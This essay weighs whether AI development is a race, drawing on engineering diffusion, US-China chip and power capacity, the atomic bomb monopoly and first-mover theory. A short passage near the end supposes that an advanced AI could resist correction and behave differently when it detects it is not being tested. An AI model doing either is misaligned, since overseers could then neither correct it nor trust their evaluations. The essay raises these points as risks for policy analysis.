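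Ding's example for the period from 1870 to 1914 is machine tools, which cut and shape metal. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and made very sophisticated tools, but American firms used machine tools in more industries, to make standard parts that fitted any copy of a product. Ding attributes this wider use to the supply of engineers. The Morrill Act of 1862 helped create public universities across the country, many of which trained mechanical engineers, and private bodies such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia linked them to industry. Britain trained too few engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory, and they had weak links to its factories.

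The supply of engineers cannot be the whole explanation. By 1913 the United States had about 97 million people, more than twice as many as Britain, along with abundant coal and iron ore and a huge home market protected by high tariffs. Its share of world manufacturing would have risen a lot even if its engineers had been mediocre. So the American case is good evidence that a country can win without pioneering, but weaker evidence that skill at diffusion was the reason it won. Cort's case does not have this problem, because it concerns timing within one country. Britain had his invention for about thirty years before the invention contributed much to growth.

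A government that accepted Ding's argument would train large numbers of ordinary engineers and worry less about recruiting a few stars. It might also give small firms vouchers to buy help from universities and research institutes. It would expect to wait, since Ding thinks AI may take about four decades to measurably raise national productivity if it behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies.

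The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people change how they work. Companies can release better models every few months, but a hospital still has to find out whether a tool is safe, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electrification. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

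### The case for a second Great Divergence

Economists at the White House are more impressed by early leads. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from historians' name for the way industrialising countries pulled away from the rest after the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person in Britain was about three times China's in 1820 and about nine times in 1913. The Council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, and lists the measures on which America leads, including investment and computing power. The White House returned to the theme three months later in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

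The Council offers little history to support the parallel, and that history supports only part of it. The Great Divergence separated countries that industrialised from those that did not, but Britain did not keep its lead among the industrialisers. The United States and Germany caught up within a few decades, and Japan, which began to industrialise in earnest only after 1868, still ended up rich. Coming second did a country little harm compared with staying out for generations.

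In *The Great Divergence* (2000), which the Council cites, Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were not far behind England until late in the eighteenth century. In his account, England pulled ahead because its coal was conveniently located and it could draw on the land and resources of the Americas. If he is right, access to scarce inputs mattered more than having the ideas first. In AI, the obvious candidates for such inputs are chips and electricity.

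In this comparison, America and China are both early industrialisers. The countries that hardly use AI have the most to fear from a second divergence. The Council reports that low-income economies accounted for less than 1 per cent of generative AI use in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity.

How far countries diverge would also depend on how much AI adds to output. The Council, which mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, collects estimates for the United States that range from about 1 per cent of GDP to 45 per cent over ten years. A gain of 1 per cent would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between countries' growth rates. A gain of 45 per cent would add about 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, and a country that missed out on that for a generation would fall far behind.

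### Chips

America's advantage over China is largest in chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's newest chip does roughly a seventh as much computing as Nvidia's B300. Together these differences leave Huawei producing about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

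Researchers compare different chips by measuring them in "H100-equivalents", named after the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

Experience alone would not produce such a gap. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and 2026 combined, Nvidia's output of chips is about 4.5 times Huawei's. By Wright's law, with costs falling 20 per cent per doubling, that should make Nvidia's chips some 38 per cent cheaper. In fact Epoch AI reckons that a dollar spent on a B300 buys about 3.4 times as much calculation as a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip, which amounts to a price about 70 per cent lower, and Nvidia's price includes an enormous profit. (The two chips may be about level on memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work.)

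Most of the difference comes from Huawei's limited access to advanced chipmaking machines and memory. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

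The history of solar panels is a reason not to assume this gap will last indefinitely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reports in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese designs took nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. The controls that deprive Huawei of good machines have also given it customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and a manufacturer learns by filling orders. Still, Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, which is a very long lag in AI, though a short one in the history of manufacturing.

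### Electricity and data centres

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Chan reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, about 80 per cent of it solar and wind. A new transmission line can take four to eight years in rich countries, and the United States imports many of the transformers it needs, some of them from China.

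Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find that Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under a year. America still has more data centres, with 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, by their count, against just over 24 in China. DIGITIMES (2026), in *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces*, expects America to keep a substantial lead through 2030.

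A rough calculation suggests that power constrains data centres less in China than in the United States. If every Chinese data centre ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 210 billion kilowatt-hours, or 2 per cent of the electricity China generates. American data centres would use about 490 billion, or 11 per cent of American generation. Real data centres use less than this, but the comparison suggests that China could build several times as many as it has now before power became its main problem.

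The chips inside the data centres are a bigger limitation. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. A building cannot run more computers than it can cool, so they estimated from the cooling units on the roofs that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI computers. Moving fan blades and a plume of vapour helped them judge which buildings were in use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

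They estimate that the three working buildings have a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be only about 12 per cent.

Growth at the site may not help much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028, but Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger would by then have around 3 per cent of the largest centre's capacity.

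Estimates of America's overall lead over China in computing capacity range from about two to one to nine to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives America nine times as much AI compute as China. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts America's compute advantage at roughly seven to one. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese engineer's figures of 46 per cent of global computing capacity for America and 21 per cent for China, or about two to one. America also has a little over twice as much data-centre capacity as China. The most likely explanation for the range is that the lower ratios count buildings, power and ordinary servers, of which China has plenty, while the higher ones count advanced AI chips. Consistent with this, Everlyn and colleagues find that China has a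 shortage of AI capacity but high vacancy in its older data centres.

None of these counts includes everything that Chinese developers use. Those developers also rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

### China's other races

Chinese policymakers care more about deployment than about AGI, and they want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Chan describes China as running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, while also trying to make its own chips. Some of this is out of necessity, since companies short of compute have good reason to economise on it. DeepSeek and others favour designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, which makes the model cheaper to run.

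If Ding is right, the race to adopt AI matters most, but it is hard to tell who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that surveys of the two countries contradict one another. A 2024 survey by the software company SAS found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 16 per cent of working-age people in China. SAS surveyed decision-makers at organisations, while Microsoft drew partly on data from its own products, which may miss much of the AI use in China.

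According to *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, the Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A country could get a long way towards such a target through sales of new phones, without changing how its factories work.

American figures depend just as heavily on the question asked. The Council of Economic Advisers cites one survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI in 2024. It also cites Census Bureau data in which about 10 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4 per cent two years earlier. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that, by December 2026, the Census Bureau found about a quarter of businesses were using AI, although this figure may cover more kinds of use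 than the earlier one.

AI adoption has been fast by historical standards. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and took until 1919 to pass half. But a firm counts as a user of AI long before it has reorganised anything. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. So Narayanan and Kapoor look wrong if they meant that few people would try AI for years, but they still look right that rebuilding work around it is slower.

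Robots are the part of AI that most resembles traditional manufacturing. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics, while the United States installed about 34,000. Chan reports that one Chinese company, Unitree, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If their cost follows Wright's law and falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, it will be about two-thirds lower by the time that output reaches 160,000. Chinese robot makers can also use suppliers that already serve the country's electric-car, battery and phone industries.

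American companies lead in self-driving technology and in the models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match Chinese production. A country with good robot software and no factories might lose out, as the inventors of the solar cell did. But it might do well if the software is harder to make than the hardware and competition among Chinese factories eliminates the profit on hardware.

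### Free copies, scarce machines

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, whereas a company that has mastered making steel or solar panels must still pay to produce each ton or panel. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, a company on the other side of the world can download it the same day. Britain could not have shared its machine tools with America so easily, even if it had wanted to. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

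Experience in producing AI is also a poor guide to its cost. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text, at a given level of ability, has been falling at least ninefold a year. If experience alone explained this, and each doubling of cumulative output cut the price by 20 per cent, cumulative output would have to grow about 900-fold every year. Most of the fall must come from better chips and algorithms, and the algorithms often become available to rivals.

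But even free models need chips to run, so a country with more chips can run more AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says chip production limits the growth of AI because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Parrack argues that having more chips will matter more as AI improves, since each additional chip could support more AI workers across the economy. RAND's researchers have modelled how deploying AI in this way might in turn affect a country's lead.

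The limited supply of chips complicates the claim that China can win by diffusion. Nineteenth-century manufacturers needed engineers to spread machine tools, but they could always make more tools. Companies need engineers to spread AI too, but they also need chips, and American companies control most of the limited supply. Chinese factories may be readier than American ones to use AI but still have to ration it.

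## Does AI resemble the nuclear race?

Leads in manufacturing passed from country to country over decades, and the countries that lost them mostly stayed rich. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb expect one side to finish first and everyone else to suddenly have to fear it. The United States finished first, in July 1945, and no other country had a bomb for four years, so we can check what it gained by winning.

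### A race that Germany had already left

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases energy. If each split also releases enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the result is a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. By the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and that August he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt.

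For three years the Americans did little to develop an atomic bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a badly run committee whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists. The Manhattan Project proper began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times what the government had spent in the previous three.

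The whole bomb programme cost $1.83 billion, about nine days of American war spending. Spending on it peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, a share that would be roughly $125 billion a year today. Ahamed estimates that investment in AI is 2 to 3 per cent of GDP, so companies are already putting a much larger share of the economy into AI than the US government ever put into the bomb.

Germany had dropped out of the race three months before Groves started. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), the armaments chief Albert Speer and the German physicists thought in June 1942 that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. Research continued on a small scale. To sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, a reactor needs a material that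 slows neutrons down, because slower ones are more likely to split atoms. The Americans mainly used graphite. Ord reports that the Germans mismeasured its quality, ruled it out and had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. They came close to a chain reaction only in early 1945, whereas Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved one in December 1942.

The Bulletin's article accepts that American scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Their governments' lack of effort to find out more is harder to excuse. Ord is puzzled that Britain and America did very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings, even though they went to great trouble to sabotage its heavy water supply. In November 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work continued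 as before at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

By then the project had another possible target, Japan. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the project. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the danger of a German bomb partly excused it.

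### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Britain tested its first in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

Spies helped the Soviet programme. By 1944 its head, Igor Kurchatov, was reading a batch of about 3,000 stolen pages, and in October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Ord gives the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951, which would have been useful to Washington but still temporary.

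After Fuchs's report, the Soviets had the design for a bomb but lacked the material. They took almost four years to build one because they still needed to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. Uranium they seized in Germany brought forward their first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, it gave away one of its most important secrets: that an atomic bomb was feasible. Before 1945 no government could be sure that it could build one at a price it could afford. A British committee estimated in 1941 that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times that. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. OpenAI similarly showed rivals that reasoning models were feasible when it released o1, though the stakes were much lower.

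The gap was shorter for the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusing atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. America tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the American lead was about nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts.

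In August 1957 the Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile successfully, and many American experts concluded that it was far ahead in building them. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had four such missiles, against about forty American ones. This was the second time in twenty years that the United States had hurried to build a weapon in the mistaken belief that a rival was doing the same.

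### What did the monopoly buy?

For most of the time that America was the only country with atomic bombs, it had very few of them.

| Year | Official count of US warheads | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the others from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. About a month after Nagasaki, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. By either count, they did not have 123 until 1949, the year the US monopoly ended.

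The bombs were also hard to use. Early ones weighed about five tons, and a team of specialists needed around two days to assemble one. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949 and the first lightweight one to May 1952. At the start of 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. In January 1949 its new bomber commander, Curtis LeMay, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

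In 1949 the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe and most of the American army had gone home. That May, a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied what would happen if every atomic attack in the war plan succeeded. It concluded that Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, but that the Soviet Union would not necessarily surrender and its army could still overrun Western Europe.

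President Truman wanted to avoid using the bomb again. He told advisers during the Berlin crisis of 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon, since it killed women and children, and he kept the stockpile in civilian hands. A threat that a president is so reluctant to carry out gives him little leverage in a negotiation over Poland.

Byrnes went to London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing. While only the United States had the bomb, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Stalin blockaded West Berlin and Mao Zedong's armies won most of China.

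Historians do credit the American nuclear monopoly with some influence. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that it probably made Stalin more careful about using force, for fear of starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. During the Berlin blockade, for example, Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Melvyn Leffler argues in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) that the monopoly gave American officials the confidence to risk provoking Moscow, such as by rebuilding western Germany. These benefits were real but fell far short of dominance, and nobody can be sure how Stalin would have behaved without an American bomb.

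America also never had a nuclear monopoly and the means to exploit it at the same time. In 1946 it had the world's only atomic bombs, but just nine of them by the official count. By 1955 it had 2,422, against perhaps 200 Soviet ones, and could have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning country. But by then the Soviet Union could have destroyed some American or European cities in return.

### Preventive war and the Baruch Plan

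Some Americans wanted to use the advantage while they had it. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could become a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that such thinking was surprisingly common in the American government and armed forces, and continued after the Soviet test. In 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

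Truman never gave one. He was reluctant, and the military case was poor. The stockpile was small, the Soviet army might have taken Western Europe, and bombed factories can be rebuilt. To keep the monopoly for good, the United States would have had to occupy a huge country or bomb it again every few years. American officials also thought the monopoly would last until about 1953. NSC-68, a strategy review written for Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war because it might fail and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

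The alternative was to give up the bomb. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Inspectors would not have to guess what a country's reactor was for, because any country running its own would be breaking the rules. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in June, adding that no country could veto the punishment of violators and that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

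The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which America would destroy its bombs first and the countries would discuss inspection afterwards. In July, while diplomats were still talking, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going further.

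Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode for lessons about powerful technologies. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though it may be "tenuous and cynical", and that secrecy may do harm. A fairer plan might still have failed. Stalin had set up a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel around the Soviet Union. Congress was about as unlikely to give up American bombs in return for a promise.

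The treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968. Hatz summarises an argument that it was possible only because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Proponents of this argument expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and what each would gain from restraint.

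### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, called for a new Manhattan Project. According to MeriTalk, an AGI programme was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. So even this proposal would mostly have paid private companies to go faster. The commission offered little evidence that China had its own crash programme to reach AGI, which is uncomfortably similar to the mistake about Germany.

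President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) has since called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on one platform to speed up research on problems such as fusion and new materials. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), and universities lead 168 of them. Federal commitments come to just over $5 billion, less than 1 per cent of what four technology companies are spending on capital projects this year. The programme is meant to spread AI through science, which Ding would probably approve of, rather than to win a race to build a decisive device.

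The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says America is in a race for superintelligence, but the prize it describes is that of a manufacturing race: whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards.

Scholars have used the comparison more carefully. Hatz searched two databases of academic articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, and followed up their references. She kept 43 that were mainly about AI's risks or governance, drew explicitly and more than briefly on nuclear history, and made recommendations. They fell into four groups, on the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

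Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. She bases this on how these works use it. Some authors borrow a concept and change it, such as by proposing that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others conclude that a nuclear institution would not work for AI. Many have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most works that examine the idea stress that software would be much harder to track than uranium. Remembering the Baruch Plan also makes it easier to take bold proposals seriously.

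One problem with this finding is that Hatz's selection rules favour authors who thought nuclear history had something to teach. And if showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a success for the analogy, it is hard to see what would count as a failure. Her review is a good guide to how people use the comparison, but whether the comparison can predict what an AI leader would gain depends on the details.

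### Who builds it, and who would notice?

The American government owned the Manhattan Project, though companies such as DuPont and Chrysler did much of the work as contractors. A commentary in the South China Morning Post argues that under the Genesis Mission the American state has gone from owner to "a mere tenant" of the technology companies. An American president could decide alone whether to use the bomb and could have shut the project down, but to stop the leading AI companies, a president would need new laws, or emergency powers that would be challenged in court.

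Private ownership also makes a lead harder to keep secret. Los Alamos had no customers, whereas an AI company has to sell access to its models, and people who use a model can learn from it. Its researchers can also move to a competitor for more money. Governments could impose military secrecy on AI, but doing so might slow their own side down. The National Interest (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project owed its success more to decades of open science and to European refugees in America than to three years of secret work.

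Gibbons thinks the comparison is most useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, and the heads of a few AI companies can release models that might eventually harm millions. The harm from AI would be less direct, because it would depend on what other people did with the models.

The nuclear race also had an unmistakable result. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium to explode, so a country with nine-tenths of that amount has no weapon. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, American aircraft picked up the fallout within days, and Truman announced the news within a month. AI developers, by contrast, don't agree on what would count as AGI. They release one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and can sell them long before anyone has built AGI.

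This should reduce the penalty for coming second, because a slightly worse model is still worth a lot. It also makes it easier for countries to race to match an advance that does not exist. The Bulletin's article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who has pointed out that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match it. Conversely, a company could use a much better model privately for months, and its rivals might not find out.

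### Uranium and chips

AI resembles the nuclear race most closely in how the money is spent. About 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mostly to separate the kind of uranium that explodes from the much more common kind that does not. About 8 per cent went on scientific work. Similarly, the ideas in frontier AI come from a small number of people, but most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

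During the war the United States and Britain tried to control the world's uranium, and by the end they had about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. This hindered the Soviets for a while but could not work in the long run, because low-grade ore is common. American export controls on AI chips are a similar attempt, but they have a better chance of lasting because hardly any company can make the most advanced lithography machines.

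Better methods can make such controls less effective even if the controls are successfully enforced. Ord notes that the wartime programmes gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges, but that small teams made centrifuges work soon after the war, about fifty times more efficiently than the other methods. Since then, a country has needed far less industry to make a bomb. Algorithms have a similar effect in AI when they reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability.

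Chips and uranium differ in other ways that matter for enforcing a treaty. According to a study of compute governance cited by Hatz, chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they give off no radiation, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the release of a trained model. Fuchs could give the Soviets a bomb design, but they still had to make the plutonium. A spy who stole a model's trained parameters would deliver the finished product, and the recipient would need only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train.

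### A weapon and a general-purpose tool

AI differs from the atomic bomb because it is useful every day without a war, for work such as writing software and designing drugs. The bomb could destroy Moscow, but America's monopoly gave it little advantage when nobody was willing to use the weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a general-purpose technology differs so much from a nuclear one that basing policy on the comparison is a mistake. A treaty could try to keep nuclear weapons to five countries, but keeping AI to five would deny the others much of modern medicine, science and business.

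The disappointing American nuclear monopoly, which people sometimes cite, is weak evidence that a lead in AI would not give anyone dominance either, because some of the reasons for the disappointment would not apply. At the end of the war the United States was producing enough uranium for one bomb every two months. A company that finished training a much better model could run thousands of copies the same day, on chips it already had. It could use them for research, weapons design or computer hacking without threatening anybody, so no president would have to decide whether to kill a city's inhabitants.

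The nuclear record is better evidence about coercion. The atomic bomb frightened other countries, but America still could not get its way in Eastern Europe, because Stalin had an army there and doubted that Truman would go to war over it. The leader in AI would face the same doubt if it tried to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, unless its AI could disable the rival's nuclear deterrent.

### Would the winner control it?

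The largest difference between the nuclear race and the AI race is that a bomb has no goals, while an advanced AI system might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. If it did, the first to build it would not necessarily have won anything. Once Truman had the bomb, the remaining questions were about what he and other people would do with it. This difference removes one of the main reasons for racing. American scientists wanted the bomb so that Hitler would not be the only person who had it, but if nobody could control a superintelligence, it would matter much less who built it.

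The Manhattan Project did face a danger of this general kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated, correctly, that it would not. But in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. AI developers don't yet have an agreed way to calculate the danger. They can test how a model behaves, but a capable enough model might behave differently when it detects that it isn't being tested.

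Some people hope that the leader in AI could use its lead to work on safety before finishing the most powerful systems. Ord doubts this. Soviet spies typically got key ideas between two months and two years after the Americans or British had them, and he expects a modern project with security as tight as Los Alamos's to leak at about the same rate. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving hardly any time for safety work, so he concludes that this work has to happen alongside AI development. He may be too pessimistic about the time, since the Soviets needed almost four years to turn Fuchs's report into a bomb, and a rival short of chips might also be slow. But his conclusion still seems right, because nobody knows how long the safety work would take.

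## What does "first-mover advantage" mean, and do AI companies have it?

A "first-mover advantage" is a gain that comes from being early. Prospectors, manufacturers and the builders of the atomic bomb all had one, though it was rarely as large as they had hoped. People who write about AI use the term for at least four different things.

### Four advantages with one name

In business, a first-mover advantage is a benefit that a firm gets from entering a market early. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) lists profit, market share and survival as forms it can take. If the first firm in a market also has the best engineers, it may owe its success to them rather than to its timing.

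A lead in capability means having the better product or weapon today, and it lasts until somebody matches it. Google had one in web search, although it started years after AltaVista and Yahoo.

When military strategists talk about first-mover advantage, they usually mean the advantage of attacking first. Egypt had more aircraft than Israel in 1967, but Israel destroyed most of them on the ground on the morning of 5 June. This kind of advantage disappears if the victim can still hit back, which is why nuclear powers keep missiles in submarines.

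Finally, some people mean a lead so large that it becomes permanent. Something has to make such a lead grow, or followers would eventually catch up.

An argument for racing can start with one of these advantages and end with another. For example, someone might argue that ChatGPT came early and made OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it pays to be first in AI; that American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones; and that whichever country reaches AGI first will therefore dominate the other for good. This argument moves from sales to capability to permanent power without explaining why a lead of a few months would become permanent. There might be a reason, and recursive self-improvement is the usual candidate, but whoever makes the argument has to supply it. Someone who adds that America should attack Chinese data centres while it is still ahead has switched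 to another kind of advantage again. Being ahead doesn't mean that an attack would disarm the other side, as Harmon's committee found when it studied the plan for bombing the Soviet Union.

Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they conclude from the success of Google and Facebook, both latecomers, that no country need worry about coming second to superintelligence. MySpace could not use its head start to stop Facebook from existing, but a government with a large enough lead in AI might be able to do something like that to a rival.

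### Why arriving early might pay

In 1986, business schools and consultants were telling firms to be first to market, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery began arguing about first movers at Stanford that summer, and in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) they reviewed the research and asked how being early was supposed to help.

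Lieberman and Montgomery identified three ways a pioneer can gain an advantage. It may keep a technological lead through patents, secrecy or the kind of learning that Wright measured in aircraft factories. It may secure scarce assets first, such as the best sites, a raw material or a place in customers' minds. Its customers may also face switching costs. An office that changes its software has to retrain its staff, and a frequent flyer who changes airlines has to start collecting points again. Ten years later, around the time of *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, they added network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as more people use it.

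Followers have advantages too, one of which is that copying is cheaper than inventing. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent, and that within four years they had duplicated 60 per cent of the innovations. Followers can also wait to see which design customers want, and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. When technology or customers' needs change, they may respond sooner, because a pioneer is often reluctant to replace a product that still sells. For example, Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer and did very well from it until personal computers arrived.

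A pioneer can have the right product and still lose the profit. The economist David Teece explained how in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). To make money from an invention, a firm usually also needs what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and a repair service. If the invention is easy to copy and these assets are scarce, the owners of the assets will get most of the profit. The British company EMI launched the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for it. But hospitals needed training and servicing, which General Electric was much better placed to provide in America, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

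Sometimes the complementary products that a first mover needs arrive too late. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of chip-printing machines, which need patterned masks and light-sensitive chemicals that other companies make. Firms that were first with a new generation of machines did badly if those suppliers were not ready.

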